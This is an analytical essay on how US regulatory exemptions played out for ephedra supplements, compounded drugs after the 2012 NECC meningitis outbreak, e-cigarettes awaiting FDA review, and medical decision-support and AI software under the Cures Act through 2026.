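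### What the 1994 Act exempts

In the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*, Congress defined a dietary supplement as a product that people swallow to supplement their diet and that contains a vitamin, mineral, herb, amino acid or similar ingredient. It classed supplements as food but took their dietary ingredients out of the definition of "food additive". A company therefore needs no approval to use these ingredients, and does not even have to conclude that they are generally recognized as safe (GRAS).

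Under the Act, a company need not tell the FDA anything about an ingredient that was on sale in the United States before 15 October 1994. At least 75 days before selling a newer ingredient, the company must send the FDA its reasons for expecting it to be safe, unless the ingredient was already in the food supply in the same chemical form. The company does not need the FDA's agreement to start selling.

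To remove a supplement from the market, the FDA generally has to show that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label recommends. The government must prove every element, and the Act requires courts to decide the issues afresh. The test is easier for the FDA to meet when an ingredient is new, because the agency can treat it as illegal if there is too little information to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe. But ephedra was an old ingredient. Solaray, a brand whose owner later challenged the ban, had sold an ephedra supplement since 1988.

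The Act did not require companies to register with the FDA, tell it which products they made, or pass on complaints, as Marcia Crosse of the GAO explained to a House subcommittee in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (2003). The FDA had to rely on voluntary reports of problems from consumers, doctors and companies.

### The 1997 proposal

Ephedra is a shrub that Chinese physicians have traditionally used to treat asthma and hay fever. Its active ingredients, the ephedrine alkaloids, are stimulants that can raise heart rate and blood pressure. American companies often combined ephedra with caffeine.

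By 1997 the FDA had more than 800 reports of harm from products thought to contain ephedra, more than for any other supplement. Some described strokes in young adults. In August 1996, over half the members of the agency's Food Advisory Committee had concluded that nobody could identify a safe level and recommended removing the products from the market. Most of the others thought a fairly low dose would be reasonably safe.

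The FDA chose the milder course. In June 1997 it proposed to ban supplements that contained 8 milligrams or more of ephedrine alkaloids per serving or combined them with caffeine or other stimulants, and to require a warning against using the products for more than seven days.

Industry groups and the Small Business Administration's advocacy office criticized the evidence, and the House Committee on Science asked GAO to examine it. GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (1999) found that the 8-milligram limit was based on only 13 reports. In three of them, a doctor had written that the supplement was not the cause, and another concerned an attempted suicide. The FDA had supported the seven-day limit with studies of people who had taken ephedrine or similar drugs for months or years. GAO also checked a random sample of 92 reports from the whole collection and found that 39% did not include how much the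 person took and 62% had no medical records.

The proposed limit also seemed odd compared with the rules for medicines. Asthma remedies with synthetic ephedrine were sold without a prescription at 12.5 to 25 milligrams a dose, and the FDA considered them safe if people followed the label. The agency answered that it was seeing harm from the herbal products at lower doses than from the drugs. The asthma remedies also carried warnings for people with heart disease or high blood pressure, and they treated a disease.

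GAO thought the reports serious enough to justify further work, and it did not conclude that ephedra was safe. On 31 March 2000 the FDA concluded that ephedra supplements posed a significant public health hazard. Three days later it withdrew the limits on dose and duration.

GAO's criticisms were mostly fair, but the exemption was one reason the evidence was poor. Companies did not have to run trials, so there were few. According to the Department of Justice's later brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, the FDA thought it would be unethical to sponsor its own trials after so many reports of serious harm. It therefore had to rely on voluntary complaints, many of which were incomplete.

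The ban on combining ephedra with caffeine remained a proposal. In September 2001 the FDA banned over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine with a stimulant, but supplement companies could still sell much the same mixture.

### The complaints in Metabolife's files

Metabolife International, a San Diego company, was the largest maker of ephedra supplements. Its main product, Metabolife 356, contained ephedra and caffeine. In April 1998, while the FDA's proposal was pending, the company's president, Michael Ellis, wrote to the agency that no consumer had ever notified Metabolife of a serious adverse event caused by the product. The company's lawyer repeated the claim in February 1999. By then Metabolife had received at least 138 reports of significant problems, including heart attacks, strokes and seizures, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's staff report *Adverse Event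 Reports from Metabolife* (2002).

The FDA had been asking the industry for such records since 1997. Metabolife handed over more than 13,000 reports only in August 2002, after newspapers revealed that the Justice Department was investigating its statements. GAO later counted 14,684 call records that mentioned at least one adverse event. Most had little detail, and in some the only evidence of an adverse event was a single word. Among the records of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths, 40% showed how much the caller had taken, and in 97% of those the amount was within the label's limits. Three reviewers paid by Metabolife found no evidence that the product was dangerous.

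Metabolife had no legal duty to pass on these calls, so it would have broken no reporting rule if it had filed them away and written no letters. A drug company would have had to report an unexpected hospitalization, a life-threatening reaction or a death to the FDA within 15 days. Prosecutors charged Ellis and the company with making false statements, and Ellis pleaded guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (2008) announced his sentence of six months in custody and a $20,000 fine.

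### What the trials could show, and what the case reports could

The federal health department asked a research centre at the non-profit research organisation RAND to review all the evidence on ephedra. RAND released its findings in February 2003. The reviewers found 52 controlled trials of ephedra or of ephedrine, its main active ingredient. For weight loss, they pooled 20 trials in which 678 people had taken ephedra or ephedrine, according to a summary by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Only five of the 20 had tested the herb itself.

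Trials can show cause and effect because they compare people who took a substance with similar people who did not. RAND's researchers reported in *Efficacy and safety of ephedra and ephedrine for weight loss* (2003) that users lost about 0.9 kilograms a month more than people on a placebo. No trial lasted longer than six months, so nobody knew whether the weight loss continued after that. Users also had 2.2 to 3.6 times the odds of palpitations and of psychiatric, nervous-system and digestive symptoms.

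The trials recorded no deaths, heart attacks or strokes, but they were too small to show that ephedra was safe. Even combined, they could detect a serious event only if it affected at least one user in 1,000. If ephedra caused a stroke in one user in 10,000, it would cause about 100 strokes among a million customers, but the chance of seeing even one among 3,000 trial participants taking it would be only about one in four.

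Case reports can reveal rare events among millions of users, but they lack a comparison group. Some young people have strokes without taking ephedra, so the reports cannot show how many ephedra users would have had one without it.

To separate stronger reports from weaker ones, RAND called a case a "sentinel event" if records documented the event, showed that the person had taken the substance within the 24 hours before it, and showed that doctors had looked for and excluded other causes. RAND dropped the 24-hour condition for psychiatric cases. The table compares two counts of the reports in Metabolife's files with the number of ephedra cases from all sources that met RAND's criteria.

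| Event | Metabolife files, congressional staff count | Metabolife files, GAO count | All sources, sentinel events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Heart attack | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Stroke | 24 | 26 | 9 |
| Seizure | 40 | 43 | 3 |

Five psychiatric cases bring the total to 22 sentinel events for ephedra, out of more than 18,000 reports that the reviewers screened. They classed another 43 as possible. About half the sentinel events for ephedra and ephedrine involved people aged 30 or younger, which is worrying because heart attacks and strokes are rare at that age. But RAND warned that even a sentinel event did not prove that ephedra was the cause, and recommended a case-control study. Researchers would compare past ephedra use in people who had suffered a stroke, for example, and similar people who had not. Such a study is much quicker and cheaper than a trial large enough to detect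 rare events.

### The ban and the court rulings

In February 2003, the baseball player Steve Bechler died after taking an ephedra supplement. His death drew wide attention to ephedra, but it added only one more case report to the evidence. Illinois banned ephedra that year, and General Nutrition Centers, the country's largest specialty retailer of supplements, stopped selling it.

In March 2003 the FDA asked for comments on whether ephedra met the Act's test for an illegal supplement. It published *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) on 11 February 2004, and the ban took effect two months later. The record for the rule was more than 133,000 pages long.

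The FDA got around the weakness of the case reports by reading "unreasonable risk" as a comparison of risks with benefits. Ephedra's known pharmacology and several studies showed that it raised blood pressure and heart rate, which exposes users to heart attacks and strokes. The best evidence of benefit was for modest, short-term weight loss, which was too little to improve anyone's health as far as the FDA could tell. The agency did not have to estimate how many people ephedra had killed, because even a fairly small risk was unreasonable if there was almost no benefit.

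Solaray's owner, Nutraceutical, sued. Solaray's label recommended less than 10 milligrams of ephedrine alkaloids a day, and the FDA had little direct evidence about doses that low. The agency relied on calculations by a scientist, Mario Inchiosa, who started from a study in which infusions of epinephrine (adrenaline), a related but much more potent substance, raised heart rate and blood pressure. He adjusted for the difference in potency and concluded that 9 milligrams of ephedrine a day might be dangerous.

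In 2005, Judge Campbell of the federal court in Utah ruled for the company in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. Crawford*. The judge held that the Act did not call for weighing benefits, and that doing so wrongly shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers. The judge also found that a mathematical model based on another substance could not justify a ban on low doses, and that failing to identify a safe dose did not prove a dose unsafe.

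The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 17 August 2006. It held that "unreasonable" necessarily implies comparing risks with benefits, and that the burden of proof had stayed with the FDA, which had gathered all the data itself. It also accepted Inchiosa's calculations, because they used peer-reviewed data and deliberately generous margins of error. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007.

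The FDA won with far weaker evidence of deaths than the EPA had for asbestos in 1991. Both laws referred to "unreasonable risk" and put the burden of proof on the government. But the 1994 Act did not require the FDA to choose the least burdensome remedy, so the agency did not have to work out the costs and benefits of warning labels and dose limits before banning ephedra.

The company's lawyer, Jonathan Emord, objected that weighing risks against benefits is a method for drugs, and he expected more fights over it, according to Nutraceuticals World's *Battle Against Risk Benefits Continues* (2007). His worry is reasonable because companies do not have to prove that supplements work, so the FDA could find the risk of many of them "unreasonable" on slight evidence of harm. But removing one ingredient had taken the agency seven years of rulemaking and tens of thousands of comments.

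The ban came eight years after the advisory committee's 1996 recommendation. By then, lawsuits had also put pressure on Metabolife, which filed for bankruptcy in 2005 after the indictment, the ban, falling sales and numerous personal injury claims.

### The 2006 reporting law

After the Metabolife files showed that the company had kept reports of strokes and deaths to itself, Congress passed the Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act in 2006. The act requires the company named on a supplement's label to report serious adverse events to the FDA.

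Congress did not change the exemption itself. Companies must report a harm only after someone tells them about it, so harms that nobody connects with the supplement go unreported.

The FDA now receives more reports of problems with supplements, but probably still learns of only a small share of them. From February 1993 to July 2003 it received 5,574 reports about all supplements, or about 540 a year, and a study it commissioned estimated that this was less than 1% of the true number. In 2023 it received more than 2,000 reports, while it put the real annual figure nearer 50,000, according to NutraIngredients' *Sen. Durbin reintroduces Dietary Supplement Listing Act again* (2026). That would mean about 4% were reported. Both percentages depend on rough estimates of unreported events, and some of the increase in reports must come from a larger market.

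### The case for the 1994 settlement, and the fight over a product list

When Congress passed the 1994 Act, it estimated that 600 manufacturers were selling about 4,000 products, with annual sales of at least $4 billion. Five years later Metabolife alone had revenue of more than $1 billion. Congress also found that almost half of Americans regularly took supplements. Rep. Dexter's office says more than three-quarters take them now, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

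The Act's supporters had a serious argument. Congress found that supplements were safe within a broad range of intake, that safety problems were relatively rare, and that better nutrition could prevent disease and save money. It wanted officials to act swiftly against unsafe products without slowing the sale of safe ones. Senator Orrin Hatch, a leading sponsor, told the Senate that 100 million consumers wanted to be free of constant intervention by "one tiny agency" with excessive regulatory zeal (Congressional Record, 1994). When President Clinton signed the bill, he praised it for bringing common sense to supplement regulation (*Statement on Signing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*).

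The ephedra record partly supports exempting supplements from premarket approval. The FDA received 15 times as many reports about ephedra as about St. John's wort, the next most reported herb, and ephedra accounted for about 41% of all supplement reports in that decade. If harm is that concentrated, requiring approval for every vitamin pill would cost a lot and prevent little harm, so removing the few dangerous products makes more sense. But removal works only if the FDA can find those products and act quickly, and with ephedra it could not.

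The FDA still does not have a complete list of the supplements on sale. Senator Dick Durbin, who had asked for the 2002 review of Metabolife's files, proposed a mandatory list in 2022 and 2024, but both bills failed (Daily Intake's *Senator Reintroduces Dietary Supplement Legislation* (2026)). He introduced the *Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026* on 15 January 2026, and a House version followed in April. The legislation would require the company named on the label to give the FDA information about each product, including its name, a full list of ingredients, an electronic copy of the label and allergen statements.

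The supplement industry is divided over the Dietary Supplement Listing Act. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, has argued for more than a decade for a product registry that would let consumers and the FDA see what is on the market (its *CRN-Backed Product Listing Proposal Reintroduced*, 2026). The Consumer Healthcare Products Association supports the list but thinks it is not enough on its own (Vitamin Retailer's *Dick Durbin Reintroduces Dietary Supplement Listing Act*). Opponents say the act would expand the FDA's power and raise costs for responsible companies without clear benefits to public health (WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry Reacts to Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026*).

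The opponents' best point is that a company willing to sell an illegal ingredient may not list it honestly. In 2024 Durbin pressed the trade associations about tianeptine, a dangerous substance that some sellers market as a supplement. They replied that their members did not sell it and that the FDA should remove products that were already illegal.

A list would still help the FDA find every product containing an ingredient once it suspected harm, and would make it easier to act against unlisted products. It would have helped less with ephedra, because the FDA already knew that ephedra was on sale and which company sold the most. The FDA lacked good studies and the complaints the company had received, and a list would not have provided them.

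Supplement trade groups have been preparing for a new push on mandatory listing and ingredient regulation since the Democrats won the midterms, according to Stern (2026), *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*. The current bills will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes them first, and their sponsors will then have to start again.

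## Compounded drugs and e-cigarettes, 1997 to 2025

The ephedra ban left the rest of the supplement exemption in place. Congress and a federal court cut back two other exemptions further and faster. In 1997 Congress exempted drugs that pharmacies mix for individual patients from the drug approval process. In 2013, after contaminated injections from one pharmacy had killed more than 60 people, it wrote stricter rules for firms that supply hospitals in bulk. When the FDA took charge of e-cigarettes in 2016, it let products already on sale stay on the market without review. Three years later a federal judge ordered their makers to apply for authorization. Companies still sell large numbers of e-cigarettes that the FDA has never authorized.

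### Why Congress excused compounding

Compounding means mixing or altering a drug to suit a particular patient. A pharmacist may leave out a dye the patient is allergic to, or turn a tablet into a liquid for a child who cannot swallow it. Nobody could run clinical trials on a medicine made for one person, so a strict approval requirement would end the practice. For decades the FDA left the regulation of pharmacies to the states, which license them.

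By the early 1990s some pharmacies were making drugs in bulk, and in 1992 the FDA announced that it would act against those that had in effect become manufacturers. In 1997 Congress wrote a similar distinction into law, exempting compounded drugs from approval, federal manufacturing standards and some labelling rules if a pharmacist or doctor made them for an identified patient with a prescription. A pharmacist could also make limited quantities in advance, based on past prescriptions.

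Other conditions were meant to keep the exemption small. Pharmacies could not regularly copy drugs already on the market or advertise particular compounded drugs. They could send no more than 5% of their orders out of state unless their state had signed an agreement with the FDA, but the agency did not enforce that limit.

In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban, five to four, as a violation of free speech. The government had defended the ban as a way to separate compounding from manufacturing, since a firm usually needs advertising to sell on a large scale. The majority replied that Congress could have limited scale directly, for instance by barring pharmacies from selling wholesale or using commercial-scale equipment.

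The ruling also left unclear whether the rest of the exemption survived. The Ninth Circuit had held that the whole section was invalid without the advertising ban, and the Supreme Court did not consider that question. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit held that the other conditions remained in force. A pharmacy's federal duties therefore depended on its location, and in most of the country no appeals court had decided the question.

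### The New England Compounding Center

Hospitals and clinics bought sterile injections from compounding pharmacies when manufacturers ran short, charged more or sold only versions with preservatives. The New England Compounding Center (NECC) opened in Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1998 and eventually supplied customers across the country. State rules required it to have a prescription for each patient. Some customers instead sent lists of names, including those of celebrities and cartoon characters, to cover bulk orders.

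In 2002 the FDA and the Massachusetts pharmacy board investigated reports that patients had fallen ill after steroid injections from NECC. Two had symptoms resembling meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, after receiving the same steroid that caused the 2012 outbreak. The FDA let the state take the lead. The board considered a reprimand and probation, but in 2006 it settled for an agreement without formal discipline.

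The FDA sent NECC a warning letter in December 2006 about practices that included copying commercial drugs. NECC disputed the letter within weeks, but the FDA did not reply until October 2008. The agency threatened further action but did not inspect the pharmacy again before the outbreak. In July 2012 Colorado's pharmacy board reported that NECC was shipping drugs to hospitals there without prescriptions for individual patients, but Massachusetts officials did not act on the complaint.

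The legal confusion partly excuses the FDA, since NECC could argue that it was a pharmacy and therefore the state's responsibility. But both the FDA and the state had inspected the company and knew enough to be worried, and the exemption gave each a reason to leave the problem to the other.

### How Tennessee traced the 2012 outbreak

On 18 September 2012, April Pettit, a doctor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, told the Tennessee health department about a patient with meningitis caused by a mould. Moulds very rarely cause meningitis in people with healthy immune systems. The patient had received a steroid injection near the spine at an outpatient clinic about six weeks earlier.

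State officials, led by the epidemiologist Marion Kainer, looked for similar illnesses among the clinic's other patients. By 27 September they and their colleagues in North Carolina had found eight more people with meningitis, seven in Tennessee and one in North Carolina. Poor hygiene at a Tennessee clinic could not easily explain the North Carolina case. All nine patients had received preservative-free methylprednisolone acetate, a steroid, from three lots that NECC had made. The company recalled those lots on 26 September.

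NECC had shipped about 17,000 vials from the three lots to clinics in 23 states, and nearly 14,000 people had received injections. Health officials contacted them so that doctors could treat infections early. By 10 October the count was 137 cases and 12 deaths. The national public health agency, the CDC, told a Senate committee that by 14 November the count had risen to 461 cases, including 32 deaths, in 19 states. A year after the outbreak began, the CDC (2013) reported 751 cases and 64 deaths. The CDC later raised its total to 753 cases and reported that the last patient developed meningitis 26 months after the injection.

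Officials traced the outbreak quickly because the infection was so unusual and the clinics knew whom they had injected and with what.

### What Congress changed in 2013

President Obama signed the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013, 14 months after Pettit's call. The act deleted the advertising ban, which removed the doubt about the rest of the 1997 exemption. It also created a second category, the outsourcing facility, for firms that want to make sterile drugs without a prescription for each patient.

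| Question | Pharmacy filling prescriptions | Outsourcing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Does each drug need a patient's prescription? | Yes | No |
| Must the FDA approve the drug before sale? | No | No |
| Do federal manufacturing standards apply? | No | Yes |
| Who inspects? | Mainly the state | The FDA, according to risk |
| Must the firm report serious injuries to the FDA? | No | Yes |

The reversal lag was 11 years, counting from the illnesses of 2002. The new rules fit the cause of the outbreak well, because NECC's steroid was an established medicine contaminated in a dirty factory. Regular inspection of the clean rooms could have detected the mould, whereas clinical trials would not have.

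Registration as an outsourcing facility is voluntary. A firm that ships in bulk without registering loses the exemption and breaks the law, but the FDA has to find out before it can act, usually with help from a state board. Fewer than 100 facilities have registered, while thousands of pharmacies make compounded drugs under state supervision.

Congress also let compounders return to large-scale production during shortages. When the FDA lists a drug as in shortage, they may make copies that the law would otherwise forbid. After the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide ran short in 2022, pharmacies and online clinics sold compounded versions to many patients. In July 2024 the FDA warned that some people had needed hospital treatment after measuring out too much semaglutide. By February 2025 it had declared both shortages over and given compounders a few months to stop copying the drugs.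 The best argument for the shortage rule is that it gave patients a medicine many could not otherwise get or afford. But the FDA had not checked the quality or dosing instructions of the products they were using.

### How e-cigarettes stayed on sale without review

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs the FDA's authorization to sell any tobacco product that was not on the market on 15 February 2007. This exempted the cigarettes already on sale at that date, but almost every e-cigarette reached the market later.

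At first the Act applied only to cigarettes, loose tobacco and smokeless tobacco. In 2016 the FDA extended it to all tobacco products, including millions of e-cigarettes already on sale, according to GAO's *Tobacco Products*. Companies then had to show that selling each product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". To decide, the FDA weighs the benefit to smokers who may switch to something less harmful against the harm to people, many of them young, who may start using nicotine.

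Applying the rule at once would have taken e-cigarettes off the market, so the FDA used enforcement discretion. It gave makers of e-cigarettes on sale in August 2016 two years to apply and generally let them keep selling for another year during the review. In August 2017 the agency moved the application deadline to 2022. It also let products stay on the market for as long as the review took, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Federal Court Should Not Allow Further Delays in FDA Review of E-Cigarettes* (2019) describes.

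There was a reasonable health argument for waiting. Cigarettes kill nearly half a million Americans a year and faced no such deadline, and removing e-cigarettes could have sent some users back to smoking. Burr (2026) says in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* that vaping is at least 95% safer than smoking. That figure comes from an expert panel's judgement rather than measured rates of disease, but few researchers doubt that smokers who switch completely inhale far less toxic material. The FDA had also not finished telling companies what an application should contain, and did not issue its rule on this until 2021.

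### The rise in student vaping

The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days. These are the results for high schools:

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 13.4% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 11.7% | 20.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 11.3% | 14.1% | 10.0% | 7.8% |

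The 2021 figure is hard to compare with the others because many students answered from home during the pandemic. The survey also moved from paper to electronic forms in 2019, though that can hardly explain a rise of this size.

In *Federal Court Sets 10-Month Deadline for E-Cigarette Makers to Apply to FDA* (2019), the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative blamed the 78% jump in high school students' e-cigarette use in 2018 on sweet-flavoured, high-nicotine products sold without review. Its main example was Juul, a small device launched in 2015 that students could easily hide.

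The 2017 extension explains student vaping less well than the original decision to leave existing products on sale. Under the 2016 schedule, a company that applied on time could have kept selling until August 2019. Students answered the 2018 and 2019 surveys in the first half of each year, so Juul could have been on sale during both anyway. Vaping was also already common in 2014 and 2015, before the FDA had any power over e-cigarettes. The extension may still have mattered, because companies then knew they could keep expanding for years before anyone examined their products.

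### The 2019 court order and 25 million applications

Pediatricians and health groups sued the FDA in Maryland in 2018. On 15 May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority and that its delay in enforcing the law had contributed to the surge in youth vaping (Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration*). An agency may choose which violations to pursue first, but the judge held that the FDA had gone further and suspended a requirement that Congress had imposed.

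The plaintiffs had to show only that the law required review and that the FDA had no power to postpone it for years, not that any e-cigarette was dangerous. That made this exemption far easier to challenge than the one for asbestos. The clear statute also helped, whereas in the laboratory-test case the judge found that the FDA had no authority to enforce at all.

In July 2019, Judge Grimm set deadlines in his remedy order in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (Grimm, 2019). Companies had until 12 May 2020 to apply, and the FDA would have 12 months to decide, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Court Orders E-Cigarette Makers to Submit Products for FDA Review*. Grimm cited "a purposeful avoidance by the industry" of the premarket requirements. He later extended the application deadline to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic.

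The FDA received just over 1,000 tobacco applications in 2018 and 2019, and more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021. Many were for versions of the same product, because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size needs its own application. One company submitted about 4.5 million applications.

The FDA quickly rejected most of the applications because they lacked basic information. Almost 132,000 applications from those two years still had no completed review at the end of 2025, according to GAO. Across all tobacco applications from 2018 to 2025, the average review took 507 days, while the Act allows 180. GAO also found that the FDA could not tell from its data system whether it was meeting its goals for the scientific stage of review.

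### Why the 2019 lung injuries are weak evidence

In August 2019, the month after Grimm's order, health officials warned of severe lung injuries in people who vaped. By February 2020 the CDC had counted 2,807 hospitalizations or deaths, including 68 deaths.

Investigators traced the injuries mainly to vitamin E acetate, an oil that illicit sellers used to dilute the liquid in cartridges of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. CDC scientists found the oil in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and in none of the samples from 99 healthy people. Among patients whose drug use was known, about four-fifths had used THC products. Cases fell after September 2019, as warnings spread and sellers stopped using the oil.

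The FDA's deferral did not cover those cartridges, which were already illegal under federal law. Reviewing nicotine e-cigarettes would have prevented few of the injuries, if any. About 14% of the patients said they had used only nicotine, and the CDC could not rule out other chemicals in some cases. But some of these patients may have hidden illegal drug use, and millions of people had vaped nicotine for years without a similar outbreak.

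The injuries still had a large effect on policy. In September 2019 President Trump announced a plan to remove flavoured e-cigarettes from the market, and Massachusetts halted sales of all vaping products. Vape users and shop owners protested outside the White House in November. In January 2020 the FDA chose a narrower policy that prioritised enforcement against flavoured cartridges other than menthol. Many companies and students turned to flavoured disposable devices. By 2025, 66.3% of students who vaped mainly used disposables and 12.0% mainly used pods or cartridges, according to survey figures in FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026).

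The survey figures were much better evidence of harm from the nicotine deferral than the lung injuries were. The surveys directly measured use of the products the deferral covered, and Grimm had relied on the rise in youth vaping before anyone knew about vitamin E acetate.

### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

The FDA granted few of the applications that reached scientific review. By January 2025 it had authorized 30 tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes and four menthol ones, but none in fruit, sweet or dessert flavours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. Because students were strongly drawn to sweet flavours, companies had to show that a sweet-flavoured product helped adult smokers switch from cigarettes more than a tobacco-flavoured one did.

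Two companies whose applications the FDA had refused argued that the agency had changed its demands after they applied. The Fifth Circuit agreed and accused the FDA of a "regulatory switcheroo" (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that decision, holding that the refusals were not arbitrary (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*). It sent back to the Fifth Circuit only the question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had made any difference.

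The companies bore the burden of proof, so the FDA could refuse their flavours for lack of evidence, without showing that a particular liquid had harmed anyone. The EPA, which has to prove unreasonable risk, has struggled in the same court, the Fifth Circuit, to restrict much more dangerous products.

In a second case in 2025 the Supreme Court let retailers challenge refusals, which makes it easier for a manufacturer to reach a friendly court by joining with a local shop. On 19 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside more refusals, holding that the FDA had turned its test for flavours into a binding rule without first inviting public comment. Nine days earlier the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026). A successful challenge only sends the application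 back to the FDA, and the product remains illegal unless the agency authorizes it.

### Unauthorized sales in 2026

By May 2026 the FDA had authorized only 45 e-cigarette products and 26 nicotine pouches, which users place between the gum and lip (Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026)). Burr, a former senator who wants faster authorizations, cites an estimate that 86% of e-cigarettes in the United States are illicit. The exact share is uncertain, but the FDA describes a widespread illicit market.

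On 8 May 2026 the FDA revived part of the old exemption, saying it would generally not prioritize enforcement against an unauthorized e-cigarette or nicotine pouch if it had accepted and filed the maker's application. For flavours other than tobacco, the application also had to contain the data needed to judge the product's effect on public health. The policy excludes products with cartoon characters or designs that resemble toys. It also excludes applications submitted before 4 November 2021, including the many submitted in September 2020.

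This policy is narrower than the 2017 deferral because a company must first submit a substantial application. The FDA says that it cannot pursue every illegal product and that the policy will let staff focus on the worst ones. But a maker can again earn money while it waits for a decision.

Two FDA employees who enforce the vaping rules told the Associated Press that enforcement staff learned of the policy the night before it came out (*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). The agency had not invited public comment. In July, pediatricians, health groups and parents sued in the Maryland federal court, where the 2019 case had succeeded (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

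The FDA also loosened its position on flavours in 2026 by authorizing the first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, although an agency memo found that they were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026).

Large companies are also attacking the review system. Altria (2026), the tobacco company that owns the e-cigarette maker NJOY, complained in a lawsuit about long delays and a backlog of "millions of applications". GAO's figure was far lower, at 132,000, but it covered only applications from 2020 and 2021. On 28 September the FDA (2026) announced that it might replace its 2021 application rule, citing a lawsuit in Texas, the illicit market and the pace of new products.

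In October the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured liquids, asked to join the Maryland case to defend the May policy. It told the court that ending the policy could force its products off the market (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*). It did so within five months of the policy, even though the FDA had warned companies that the policy gave them no legal rights.

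## Medical software and AI, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of medical software from the FDA's authority by excluding them from the legal definition of a device. AI software that reads medical scans is still a device, and most of it needs 510(k) clearance. The federal health department tried to exempt some of it in January 2021, and Harrison.ai, a company that makes such software, tried again in October 2025. Both attempts failed, but in January 2026 the FDA adopted a looser interpretation of the 2016 exclusions.

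### What the Cures Act excluded

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists five kinds of software that the Act took out of the definition:

- software for running a health care facility
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating disease
- electronic patient records
- programs that transfer, store, convert or display certain data and results
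- some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide how to care for a patient

Few people would want the FDA to check a hospital's billing system before sale. Decision support is a harder case, because a wrong recommendation can injure someone. The Act excludes it only if it meets four criteria, which the law firms behind Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describe:

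1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitoring system.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not rely primarily on the software.

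The doctor is the safeguard in this scheme. But people tend to accept what a computer suggests, a habit known as automation bias, and the fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, not on whether they check.

The first criterion sorts software by its input data, which is a poor guide to risk. A program that finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray is a device, but one that suggests pneumonia from a doctor's notes may not be, although a wrong answer from either could do the same damage.

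Congress allowed the FDA to treat a decision support function as a device again if the agency finds, after public notice, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA would have to make that finding without the injury reports that device makers must file, because makers of excluded software are not required to file them.

| Status of the software | Is it legally a device? | Does the FDA review it before sale? | Must the maker report serious injuries? |
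|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the Cures Act | No | No | No |
| Under enforcement discretion | Yes | Not while the policy lasts | Depends on the policy |
| Exempt from 510(k) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subject to 510(k) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The guidance of January 2026

In 2022 the FDA issued guidance on its interpretation of the four criteria. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that were not in the statute. In January 2025 the FDA rejected a petition against the guidance and defended its interpretation. On 6 January 2026 it replaced the guidance without asking for public comment and, as National Law Review points out, dropped some of the positions it had defended a year earlier.

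Under the 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a single recommendation instead of several options. The new guidance drops the time-critical condition. The FDA still interprets the criterion as requiring several options, but it now says it will not enforce device requirements against certain programs that give only one.

Under the old rule on single recommendations, if only one treatment made sense, a program had to pad its answer with alternatives to escape regulation. The change on time-critical decisions is harder to defend. The software is excluded because doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, and a doctor in a hurry has the least chance to do that.

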